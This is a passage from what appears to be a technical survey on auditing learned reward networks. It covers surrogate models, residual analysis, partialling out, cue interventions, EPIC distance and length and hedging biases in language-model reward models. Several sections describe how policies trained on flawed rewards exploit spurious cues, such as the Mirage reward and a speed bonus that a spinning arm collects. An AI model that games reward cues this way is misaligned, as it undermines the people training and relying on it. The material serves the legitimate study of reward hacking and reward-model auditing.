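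The Feeding example works the same way. The surrogate that uses only the absolute distance gives −9 to every position 10 centimetres from the mouth. The residual is −1 when the spoon is in front of the mouth and +19 when it is behind. Anyone who watched the moments with the largest residuals would notice that the spoon was behind the mouth.

Large residuals are harder to interpret when the cue is less visible. The analyst can then pair each input that has a large residual with one that has the same concept values and a residual of the opposite sign. The surrogate gives both inputs the same output, so the network must be scoring them differently because of something the concepts leave out. The analyst can also cluster the inputs with large residuals and check whether those in a cluster share something, such as a part of the level or a phase of the episode. If the surrogate is a tree, the leaf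 whose residuals vary most is a good place to start.

The analyst can also train a model to predict the residual from the raw observation. If the brightness of one patch of the screen predicts the residual on held-out episodes, the analyst can test whether the reward network relies on that patch.

The analyst can also try to predict the residual from hidden activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, but the choice of layer matters. Many reward networks compute their output as a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. A linear model on that layer can therefore reproduce the network's output exactly, so the analyst learns nothing about the cue when such a model predicts the residual well. Earlier layers are more informative, especially if the analyst then finds out which inputs activate the units that predict the residual.

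There are also so many activations that a model can fit them to almost anything. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted each prompt's average reward from the activations of Qwen3-8B, a language model that had no reward training. This explained 69 to 79 percent of the variance for three reward models on the prompts used for fitting, but such activations explained only 11 to 40 percent on prompts left out of the fitting.

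*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, proposes a more systematic search using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features out of many. The contribution of feature $i$ to the reward is then $w_r^\top d_i$, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the activations and $w_r$ is the vector of weights that turns activations into the reward. The experiment would measure how few of these features account for most of the reward variance on held-out data, but *reward-lens* lists it as future work and gives no results.

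Analysts can test the whole search on a case where they know the answer. They drop a concept that the network certainly uses, refit the surrogate, and check whether the search recovers that concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly tests its models on versions of datasets with incomplete concepts.

### Testing a named suspect

Correlating a suspected cue with the residual badly understates the cue's effect when the cue is correlated with a concept, because the surrogate has already absorbed the part of the reward that both predict. To correct for this, the part of the cue that the concepts predict should also be removed before correlating the cue with the residual.

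For networks A and B, with one concept $c$ and one omitted cue $z$, the residual is $b\,e$, where $b$ is the network's weight on the cue and $e$ is the part of the cue that the concept cannot predict.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the residual with the cue | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Share of the cue's variance left after removing the concept | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Correlation of the residual with what is left of the cue | 1.00 | 1.00 |
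| Slope of the residual on the cue | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Slope of the residual on what is left of the cue | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The raw correlations, 0.31 and 0.44, equal $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the cue and the concept. The cue therefore looks more harmless the more closely it follows the concept. In network A, which responds only to the cue, the slope on the raw cue is a tenth of the true weight. Once the concept is removed from both the network's output and the cue, the correlation is perfect and the slope equals the network's weight on the cue. Subtracting that weight times $\rho$ from the surrogate's slope gives the concept's weight, which in network B is 0.93 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.3.

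This procedure, called partialling out, rests on the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem. In the notation of a surrogate, it has three steps:

1. Regress the network's output on the concepts and keep the residual.
2. Regress the suspected cue on the same concepts and keep that residual.
3. Regress the residual from step 1 on the residual from step 2.

The theorem guarantees that the slope in step 3 equals the cue's coefficient in a single regression of the output on the concepts and the cue together. *Linear Model and Extensions* proves this for least squares without assuming anything about how the data arose. *A First Course in Causal Inference* adds that step 2 is crucial but step 1 is not. Regressing network A's original output on what is left of the cue after step 2 still gives a slope of 1, although the correlation returns to 0.31. The slope of 0.10 came from the mistake of doing only step 1.

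Regressing the output on concept and cue together recovers the weights exactly, 0 and 1 for network A and 0.3 and 0.7 for network B, because the two networks contain nothing besides $c$ and $z$. A real network has other influences, so the estimated weights would have some error. Correlation between the concept and the cue multiplies the variance of these estimates by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 10 at network A's correlation and 5 at network B's. The standard errors are then about 3.2 and 2.3 times as large as they would be without the correlation, and the test needs more episodes to compensate.

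The last regression also gives slightly wrong standard errors, because the software doesn't account for the concepts that the analyst has already removed. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) gives the correction. With 300 independent observations and 60 concept features, the usual formula underestimates the variance by about 20 percent. With 10,000 observations, the difference is negligible. When the concepts are nearly as numerous as the observations, ordinary regression becomes unreliable, and *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) recommends replacing it in the first two steps with the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero.

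A linear surrogate is often too simple for a reward network. If the network's output depends on the square of the distance to a target and the surrogate is linear in distance, the residuals will curve with distance. They will then correlate with any suspect that curves in the same way, even one that the network does not use. Subtracting a linear prediction from the suspect does not remove the curve. It is safer to use the ceiling model's residuals in step 1 and an equally flexible model in step 2, both computed on held-out episodes. In the Seaquest example, this raises the correlation between the residual and "counter changed" from 0.29 to 1.

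A cue may also matter only in some situations, or raise the reward in some and lower it in others, so that its average slope is near zero. The analyst can detect such a cue by adding it to the ceiling model's features and measuring how much held-out fidelity improves. For network A, fidelity would rise from 0.90 to 1.

Errors in measuring the cue weaken all of these tests. In the earlier example, the analyst's measurement of network A's cue correlated 0.9 with the true value. Most of what remains of that measurement after removing the concept is error, so the remainder has a correlation of 0.54 with the residual instead of 1, and its slope is about a third of the true weight. The test still gives clearer evidence of the cue than the raw correlation of 0.28 does.

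### Comparing the network with the true outcome

If the residuals vary with some property of the input, the network is responding to something the surrogate omits, but this doesn't show whether it should. To investigate that, Tan and colleagues compare the surrogate with an outcome model, which uses the same features to predict what actually happened.

Both models are additive, with one curve for each feature and sometimes a surface for a pair of features. The analyst can therefore subtract the outcome model's curve for a feature from the surrogate's curve and put a confidence interval around the difference. Decision trees have no such obvious method of subtraction. For the Chicago and Lending Club scores, the researchers first rescaled the score so that it increased linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. Otherwise, a quirk of the scale would have looked like a difference in a feature's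 effect.

The surrogate of the Chicago score gave no weight to the eight features that the police say the score doesn't use, even though these features, which include race and sex, helped the outcome model to predict the outcome. This is encouraging for surrogates of reward networks, but the surrogate of the Chicago score also had the score's real inputs among its features.

For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model matched closely on the effect of earlier offences but differed elsewhere. The surrogate gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas their risk appeared to be the highest in the outcome data. It also gave African Americans a higher risk, and white defendants a lower one, than the outcomes suggested. Tan and colleagues treat such differences as leads to investigate. The differences could arise because the data contained few people in some groups (only 3 percent were between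 18 and 20), because COMPAS is simpler than the outcome model, or because it uses inputs that the data lack.

In a simulator, the true reward can serve as the outcome. If both models for the Feeding task were given the signed distance to the mouth, the surrogate's curve would keep rising behind the mouth, while the true reward's curve would fall. This comparison doesn't require suspecting a particular feature beforehand, which Tan and colleagues count as a main advantage of their approach, but it covers only the features the models are given.

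The missing-feature test is meant to detect features the surrogate lacks by correlating the surrogate's errors with the outcome model's. Even for COMPAS, the only score for which the test found evidence of missing features, the correlation was only about 0.1, probably because reoffending is hard to predict and the outcome model's errors are mostly due to chance. The size of the correlation is therefore a poor guide to how important the missing features are.

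With preference labels, the unit is a pair of trajectories. Let $y$ be 1 if the person preferred B to A and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be the probability of that choice under a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same concept features. The two errors for a pair are

$$\text{surrogate error} = [f(\tau_B) - f(\tau_A)] - [g(\tau_B) - g(\tau_A)], \qquad \text{outcome error} = y - p,$$

where $f(\tau)$ and $g(\tau)$ are the network's and the surrogate's total rewards for a trajectory. The analyst correlates the two over held-out pairs. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of both errors, so it doesn't matter which trajectory comes first. The models do not have to be readable for this purpose, and flexible ones are better, since two linear models could be wrong in the same places merely because both are linear.

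The test cannot detect a spurious cue that doesn't help predict preferences once the concepts are known. Suppose that people's choices depend only on the concept $c$ and that network A scores the trajectories. The surrogate's errors then consist entirely of the cue and the outcome model's errors entirely of chance, so their correlation is zero even though the network uses only the cue. The test becomes less informative about spurious cues as the analyst's list of legitimate reasons for reward becomes more complete. A positive result may mean only that the list omits a legitimate reason.

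If the ceiling model leaves much of the output unexplained and the test shows that the errors are uncorrelated, the network is using something that does not help to predict what people prefer. Together, these results are a stronger reason to suspect a spurious cue than either is alone, provided that both models had enough data.

### Models that keep the residual

Some researchers add a model of the residual to the concept model instead of analysing it separately. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, fit a sparse linear model to concepts detected in an image classifier's internal activity. They then freeze that model and train a second, unreadable one on the same activity to supply what is lacking:

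$$\text{prediction} = g(\text{concepts}) + r(\text{internal activity}).$$

On CIFAR100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes, the original classifier was 70.1 percent accurate, the concept model 52.0 percent and the combination 68.0 percent. For skin lesions, eight concepts nearly sufficed, with an AUC of 0.947 for the concepts alone, 0.962 for the combination and 0.963 for the original. The gain from adding $r$ therefore measures roughly how much the concepts leave out. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual part mostly corrected wrong predictions, but they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

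If an analyst built such a model of a reward network, the combined fidelity would be no evidence for the readable part, because $r$ has access to the network's own activations. The split between the parts would not show what the network responds to either. In a measure for credit scoring, *findr* (2026) makes the neural residual uncorrelated with a readable linear part, so that their variances add up, and reports the readable part's share of the total variance. For network A that share would be 0.90, although the network gives the concept no weight, because the measure attributes everything the concept and the cue have in common to the readable part.

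Training both parts together creates the opposite problem, because the model can rely on the unreadable part even where the concepts would be enough. Debot and Marra measure this by replacing the residual input with values that don't depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts contained all the necessary information and the readable part was flexible enough to use it. In a linear model that judged whether a face looked young, many of the largest weights belonged to the unreadable inputs. Penalising their use moved the weight to concepts such as grey hair and lowered accuracy only from 84.94 to 84.75 percent, so models with similar accuracy can rely on the concepts to very different degrees.

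Leaving out the residual doesn't solve this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tested this in a language model whose internal state is a sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, the concepts' share rose to 1.0 by construction, while the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. A surrogate that contains only concepts likewise attributes all its predictions to concepts, regardless of what the network relies on.

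The two parts can also carry the same information. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) studies how information about the concepts leaks into the residual part, and proposes changing each part in turn to see how much the prediction depends on it. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) added a residual part to concept models that responded poorly to corrected concepts. This improved the predictions slightly but did not make the models respond better to the corrections.

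In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) build a robot's reward as the sum of two parts, aiming to reduce the number of preferences needed. The first part is a reward available before training, such as one written by hand from the distances between gripper, object and goal. The second is a network trained on preferences, with a final function that keeps its output between −1 and 1. On a button-pressing task, success stalled at 20 percent when they retrained a reward learned from demonstrations, but reached 100 percent when they added a residual network to the same reward.

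Such a reward is convenient to audit because any cue learned from the preferences must be in the network's part. But the hand-written part does not summarise the whole reward. Cao and colleagues found the method robust even when the hand-written prior's meaning was reversed, so the network can outweigh the part a reader would look at first.

### Residuals of rewards for language models

*Poolwise* is the closest published work to this procedure on real reward models, although Modrzejewski and Radzikowski were studying why scores differ between prompts. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the part of each score that could be predicted from people's ratings of the response's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, these ratings explained 31 to 42 percent of the variance among responses to the same prompt and 6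 to 33 percent of the variance between prompts.

Most of each score therefore remained unexplained, but this cannot all be attributed to spurious cues, because the ratings are noisy. The reliability was 0.73 for the average of three helpfulness raters and only 0.26 for a single coherence rater. A reward model may respond to real coherence that the ratings don't capture.

The researchers also fitted four flexible models to numerical summaries of each response's text. The models explained 7 to 35 percent of the variance on prompts left out of the fitting. The rest probably went unexplained because of both missing information and a lack of data, as the dataset had only 519 prompts with two responses each.

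Prompt length did look suspicious. All 17 reward models and judges gave lower average scores to responses to the longer half of the prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while people's helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the halves. In 10 of the 17, the drop was clearly larger than in people's ratings. Substantial differences remained when the researchers replaced every prompt with the same short instruction, so at least part of the effect comes from the responses that long prompts receive rather than from the length of the prompts themselves.

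*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) looks for surface features in the reward that language models received during training, rather than auditing a reward network directly. It compares how much of the reward a harmfulness score explains alone and how much it explains together with simple features of the text. In two of the three training environments, harmfulness alone did not capture the reward, and surface features accounted for a sizeable part of the rest. Hedging and deflection had the strongest effects among the linguistic features. In one environment, a simulated therapy conversation, the harmfulness score and text features together explained little of the reward, and the paper concludes that little of it was recoverable from the text.

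Neither study partialled a suspected cue out of its concepts and then confirmed the result on a network with a known cue. That experiment would be easy to run on the networks that Michaud's and Tien's groups trained in simulators, but nobody appears to have published it.

### Common errors

The most common error is to treat every frame as an independent observation. Suppose an analyst has 50 episodes of 200 frames, and both the suspected cue and the residual stay nearly constant within an episode. There are 10,000 frames but only about 50 independent observations. A correlation of 0.2 is about 20 standard errors from zero if the analyst counts frames, but only 1.4 if the analyst counts episodes. The analyst should therefore resample whole episodes when computing confidence intervals, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample whole prompts. They also resample the random seeds when they compare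 training methods. The analyst has to do the same before extending a result from one network to others trained in the same way.

Testing many suspected cues produces false positives. With 60 cues, dividing the 5 percent significance threshold by 60 corrects for this and gives a threshold of about 0.0008 for each. If there are enough episodes, it is simpler to search for suspected cues in one half of them, then test those cues in the other half. Even then, a low p-value is only evidence that an association exists, and in a large dataset a trivial association will pass the test.

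Two rewards can differ and still lead to the same behaviour, so a residual can be harmless, depending on how people use the reward. If a reward model adds a constant to the score of every response to a given prompt, the best response to that prompt stays the same. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used the scores to keep the best 30 percent of responses across all prompts. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score didn't change any ranking within a prompt, yet it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

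A residual can also be small but dangerous, as with the Reacher network's dependence on speed. For each confirmed cue, the analyst should therefore report its share of the variance in the recorded data and also multiply its slope by the range an optimised policy could reach.

Finally, the residuals contain no trace of a cue that the concepts fully determine. Partialling out the concepts leaves nothing of the cue, so the regression in step 3 cannot estimate an association. Cases close to this are more likely to mislead, because the software still returns a number. An analyst should therefore report the share of the cue's variance that remains after partialling out, which was 0.10 for network A and 0.19 for network B. If that share is no larger than the error in measuring the cue, a result of "no association" is uninformative, and finding out whether the network uses the cue requires data in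 which the cue varies separately from the concepts.

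## Intervening on a suspected cue

A reward network gives an output for any input of the right shape, including inputs absent from the recorded play. An analyst can therefore construct inputs that separate a cue from a concept, even if the two always occur together in the data. Michaud and colleagues did this in the grid world, where a surrogate's residuals on ordinary play would have revealed almost nothing, by drawing images with no goal and images with two goals.

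The most detailed published interventions of this kind concern policies, and nobody appears to have used one to check a surrogate distilled from a reward network. The procedure below therefore uses numbers from the linear networks A, B and C.

### The procedure

1. Take a set of recorded inputs and make a copy of each in which only the cue differs.
2. Recompute the concept features on the copies. If any of them changed, the edit affected more than the cue.
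3. Run the network on both versions and record the change in its output, $f(x') - f(x)$.
4. Do the same with the surrogate. If its features omit the cue, its output can't change, so it misses the whole of the network's change.
5. Compute the surrogate's fidelity on the edited copies without refitting it.

All three surrogates have a fidelity of 0.90 on the original data, although network A responds only to the cue, B mostly to the cue and C mostly to the concept. The analyst can make the cue independent of the concept by giving each input the cue value of another input chosen at random. This shuffling leaves the cue's variance at 1.

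Network A's output is the cue, and its surrogate is 0.95 times the concept. Once the cue and the concept are independent, the mean squared error is 1 + 0.95² = 1.90 and the variance of the output is 1, so R-squared is 1 − 1.90 = −0.90. For network B, the surrogate's slope of 0.93 exceeds the concept's true weight of 0.3 by 0.63. The mean squared error is 0.63² + 0.7² = 0.89 and the variance of the output is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so R-squared is −0.53.

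A negative value means that the surrogate does worse than a constant equal to the network's average output. The surrogate's output still rises and falls with the concept, but the network's output now does so much less or not at all, so the surrogate's variation only adds error.

The table also gives results for two other edits, one that reverses the cue's sign and one that sets the cue to its average everywhere.

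| Network | Change in output when the cue rises by 1 | Fidelity, original data | Fidelity, cue shuffled | Fidelity, cue reversed | Fidelity, cue held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −2.71 | Undefined |
| B | 0.7 | 0.90 | −0.53 | −7.32 | −3.41 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Reversing the cue lowers R-squared more for B's surrogate than for A's, although B relies on the cue less. R-squared compares the surrogate's error with the variance of the network's output, and B's output varies little when the concept and the cue have opposite effects on it. Holding the cue constant makes A's output constant too, which leaves R-squared undefined. The drop in R-squared is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a network uses a cue, and the analyst should also report the change in the network's output.

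The surrogate's fidelity and the change in the network's output are both needed to interpret the intervention. In network C, the cue was already independent of the concept, so shuffling leaves the surrogate's fidelity at 0.90, yet the output still changes by 0.31 for each unit of the cue. This change shows that the network uses the cue, whereas a drop in fidelity would show that a concept was standing in for it.

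With random swaps, increases and decreases in output cancel, so the average change is about zero for every network. The analyst should instead regress the change in output on the change in the cue, which gives slopes of 1, 0.7 and 0.31. Refitting the surrogates on the shuffled data gives the concept's own weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.95.

The Seaquest tree behaves the same way. On the balanced set, the original tree, fitted to ordinary play, has a fidelity of −0.92, while a refitted tree has a fidelity of 0.

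The procedure also works when the surrogate's features include the cue. In the example where the analyst misread network A's cue, the linear surrogate gave the analyst's version of the cue a weight of 0.33. Raising the true cue by one unit would raise the network's output by 1 and the surrogate's by only about 0.3, so the comparison would reveal the error.

A shift in the data can have the same effect as a deliberate edit. Hwang and colleagues say that rewards learned from preferences often collapse when a spurious correlation disappears or reverses. Their test with swapped colours reverses the correlation.

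### Ways of changing the cue

With images, changing only the cue is difficult. The table compares four methods, using Seaquest's score counter as the example.

| Method | What the analyst does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking | Covers the digits with a plain colour | The patch adds a shape and edges that the network never met in training |
| Blurring | Blends the digits with a blurred copy | Enough of the digits may remain for the network to detect a change |
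| Swapping | Pastes in the counter from another moment of play | The pasted score may not fit the rest of the scene |
| Simulator | Changes the score in the game's memory and lets the game draw the frame | The new score may change something else in the game |

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, argue against grey squares because a constant colour introduces information of its own. A grey patch might, for example, make an image classifier more confident that it has been given a picture of an elephant. They use a local blur instead:

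$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M,$$

where $I$ is the frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $M$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades with distance. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Other researchers replace $A$ with a different image, chosen to add as little new information as possible.

The Seaquest network receives four frames at once, so blurring or blanking the counter in only the latest frame would itself create a change, and the network might output a reward for it. Covering the counter in all four frames avoids this. Swapping counters can test the cue more precisely while keeping the digits looking normal. Copying the earliest frame's counter into the other three removes the change, and pasting the four counters from a scoring moment into frames where no hit occurred adds one.

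Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, sort edits by what they change. A distortion changes pixels but not the state of the game. A semantics-preserving edit changes the state but keeps the concept of interest, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A "fat-hand" edit also changes something relevant that it was meant to leave alone, as may happen when the researcher moves the player. Most pixel edits are distortions, and the network's output for them may mean little because the game could not have produced the resulting images.

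Covering the score counter with a grey patch can mislead in either direction. The network might react to the patch even though it ignores the score, or the patch might push the output back to its usual value and hide a real dependence. A control edit, such as covering an equally large area of empty water, helps to distinguish these cases. Suppose that covering the counter changes the output by 0.8 on average. If covering the water changes it by 0.02, the counter probably matters. If covering the water changes it by 0.7, the network is probably reacting to patches. Two methods with different faults, such as a swap and a blur, also provide stronger evidence when they agree than either does alone.

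### Interventions on policies

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether blurring could expose a cue they had planted. They added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames to encode a strong expert's most likely action. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's action from these frames, and a control group on frames with random hint pixels. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play.

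They then blurred each part of the frame in turn and measured how much the agent's output changed. In all three games, the heatmaps of these changes clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints. The heatmaps also helped 31 students judge which of two Breakout agents was more robust. After watching ordinary video, 35.5 percent correctly chose the control agent and 48.4 percent chose the agent that relied on hints. With heatmaps, 58.1 percent chose the control agent and 25.8 percent chose the agent that relied on hints.

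This is encouraging for reward networks, since the same blurring exposed the counter in Seaquest as a cue. But the hint pixels were easy to test because they had a fixed place on the screen and no connection to the rest of the game. A cue such as joint speed can't be blurred this way because it has no location on the screen.

Atrey and colleagues checked whether such heatmaps support the explanations people draw from them. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used heatmaps as evidence, and only three of the claims came with a further experiment. They then ran their own experiments with ToyBox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers set the games' internal state directly.

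One experiment closely resembles the Seaquest case. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as prominent in the heatmaps as the player's own figure. The agent might have associated a rising score with reward. Or, because the game always unfolds in the same way, it might have used the score to look up its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 samples:

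- They reset the score to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

The agent's total reward changed under all four edits, usually because it died early. The researchers single out the two disordered displays, the resets and the random numbers, as degrading its play. The heatmaps hardly changed, and changes in the score's prominence in them correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274 across the four edits). The heatmaps located a cue that mattered but showed almost nothing about how the agent used it.

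An auditor of a reward network should therefore try several edits of the same cue. If the cue is a counter, freezing it tests whether the network depends on the counter changing, and scrambling it tests whether the order of the numbers matters. The results should be easier to interpret than in Amidar because a reward network outputs a single number for an edited transition. In Amidar, one changed action alters every later frame of the game, so effects accumulate over 1,000 steps.

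Another experiment tested a hypothesis formed by watching the heatmaps, that enemies become more prominent as they approach the player. Moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

Researchers now use the same paired design on language-model agents. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) adds an irrelevant cue to a question, such as a line imitating the header of a programming notebook, and compares how often the agent calls a tool with and without the cue. If the rate rises on questions that don't need the tool, the agent has learned a shortcut. The study supports the method, but it trains and tests policies, so it provides no evidence about which cues reward networks use.

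### Changing the behaviour instead of the picture

Wehner and colleagues explain a learned reward by intervening on the agent's actions. They take a stretch of a recorded trajectory, reset the environment to the start of that stretch, and have the agent act differently from there. The explanation consists of the original stretch, the alternative, and the average reward the network gives each. Because the alternative comes from real actions in the environment, it can't contain an impossible state.

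Their reward network learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations, rather than preferences or reward labels, in a grid world where a player rescues seven people from a burning building. To choose informative alternatives, the researchers scored each pair on six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original and short length. Their best method searched through possible sequences of actions and produced alternatives averaging about three steps.

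To measure how informative the pairs were, the researchers trained another neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a human reader. It predicted the average reward from 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the time spent using an item. Its predictions on new pairs correlated with the real values at 0.60 at most. It learned much more from pairs found by the search than from randomly generated ones.

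The stand-in resembles a ceiling model because it is flexible and uses features that the researchers chose. Even with the best rescaling, a correlation of 0.60 corresponds to an R-squared of only 0.36. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the features may have lost information, or that the pairs may have been too few or not covered enough situations. They also describe the reward network as noisy, with different outputs for apparently similar situations. A network that depended on something outside the 46 features would also show this pattern, but the study doesn't test for such a dependence.

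These explanations are better for finding a suspected cue than for testing one. When the agent takes a different route, its position, its distance to the fire and the number of people rescued may all change. The difference in reward is due to the different actions, but the analyst can't attribute it to a single property. The evidence comes from one reward function in one environment, with no human readers. The method also requires an environment that the analyst can reset.

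### Whether the reliance matters

A network can respond to a cue without changing what an agent should do. Like positive rescaling, a type of bonus called potential-based shaping is harmless. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, treat two rewards as equivalent if

$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\lambda$ is a positive number, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The potential $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Over a trajectory of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and leave $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows, and the agent's actions can't affect the starting state. In a task that ends early, the cancellation is complete only if all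 final states have the same potential.

Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to a goal, with no discounting. Each step towards the goal earns 1 and each step away loses 1, so walking in a circle earns nothing overall. If a network rewarded steps towards the goal without penalising steps away, an agent could collect reward by walking back and forth. Adding up the network's extra reward around a closed loop is therefore a quick test of whether a dependence is harmless. The Reacher network's bonus for speed would fail this test, because a spinning arm collects the bonus on every turn.

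Fidelity doesn't make this distinction. A surrogate that contains only "goal reached" could have a low R-squared because the network adds a harmless shaping bonus. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues is designed to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. Shaping changes these averages by exactly the amounts needed to cancel its effect on the first term. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two converted rewards on a chosen set of transitions, the distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores shaping, positive rescaling and added constants. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) also relies on the fact that none of these changes affects the optimal policy.

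A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other. For a finite environment, Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss, measured by reward $R_A$, is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B),$$

where $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the reward. The factor $K$ must be large enough that no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either optimal policy as in the comparison data. If a policy spends half its time in a situation that makes up one in 100,000 recorded transitions, $K$ is at least 50,000 and the guarantee is practically worthless.

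Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show the danger. The agent must travel around a wall to a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for Mirage and for a reward network trained by regression.

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture of both | True return of trained policy |
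|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression network | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random play, Mirage is closer to the true reward than the network is. Its distance of 0.017 corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.999 between the converted rewards. But a policy trained on Mirage does far worse because it learns to go to the one place where the rewards differ. The mixture of expert and random actions reveals this difference because the expert often gets around the wall and the random actions then move the agent off the usual path. A surrogate could match a reward network just as closely on recorded play while omitting a cue that a trained policy would seek out.

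In its standard form, EPIC computes averages by combining states at random, so the network has to score impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room. Careless edits have the same weakness. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) shows that impossible transitions can spoil EPIC's comparison. In a version of Reacher, EPIC put a preference-trained network slightly closer to the true reward than a regression network, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182 on random play. But the policies trained on them earned 32.8 and 82.3, so the order should have been the reverse.

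Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states. It ranked the two networks correctly, at 0.064 and 0.050. It works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the network then dominate the comparison. Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, since a transition that can't happen in training may become possible where the agent is deployed. Whether including them is worth the unreliable outputs depends on how much the environment is likely to change.

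The most direct check is to train one policy on the network's output and another on its output with the cue held fixed. If the first policy drives the cue to unusual values and earns less true reward than the second, the network's dependence on the cue matters in that environment. If the check finds no such problem, that result also applies only to that environment. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A in every test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

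## Auditing concept-based accounts of language-model reward models

A reward network that scores text is usually called a reward model. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs one number, which developers use to train a chatbot or to choose the best of several answers. To explain that number in readable terms, an analyst would describe each response by properties such as helpfulness, correctness, length, formatting or agreement with the user. A program can count words and headings, but a person or another model has to judge most of the other properties. There is also no simulator that can change one property of a text without changing the others.

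### Cues in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, and the other four scored at or near the top of RewardBench 2. To test whether length affected the models' preferences, the researchers used school maths problems, because a correct answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the wordy correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the shorter correct answer to the wrong one.

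All five models failed this test, but not all in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but it usually preferred the wordy correct answer to the wrong one. Several newer models penalised wordiness, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected. So an auditor can't assume that a length cue raises the reward.

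The researchers also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A good reward model might reasonably score a direct correct answer above a hedged one, but it should score both above a wrong answer. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged.

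Other cues were the position of an answer, agreement with the user, and similarity to a particular language model's writing style. Fein and colleagues tried to remove each cue by finding the average difference in internal activity between responses with and without it, then subtracting that direction. This worked for length, hedging and position, but not for agreement or writing style, which were too complex. A surrogate that represents agreement with a single number might have the same problem, although the study didn't test surrogates.

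Few analysts would think to list which language model wrote a response as a feature. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examines reward models on PRISM, a preference dataset with responses from 21 language models. The reward model doesn't receive the writer's name but can infer it from style. When all the candidate responses came from the same language model, performance fell substantially, especially on the training data. Some of the reward model's apparent skill may therefore have come from telling the writers apart.

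### Regressions on named attributes

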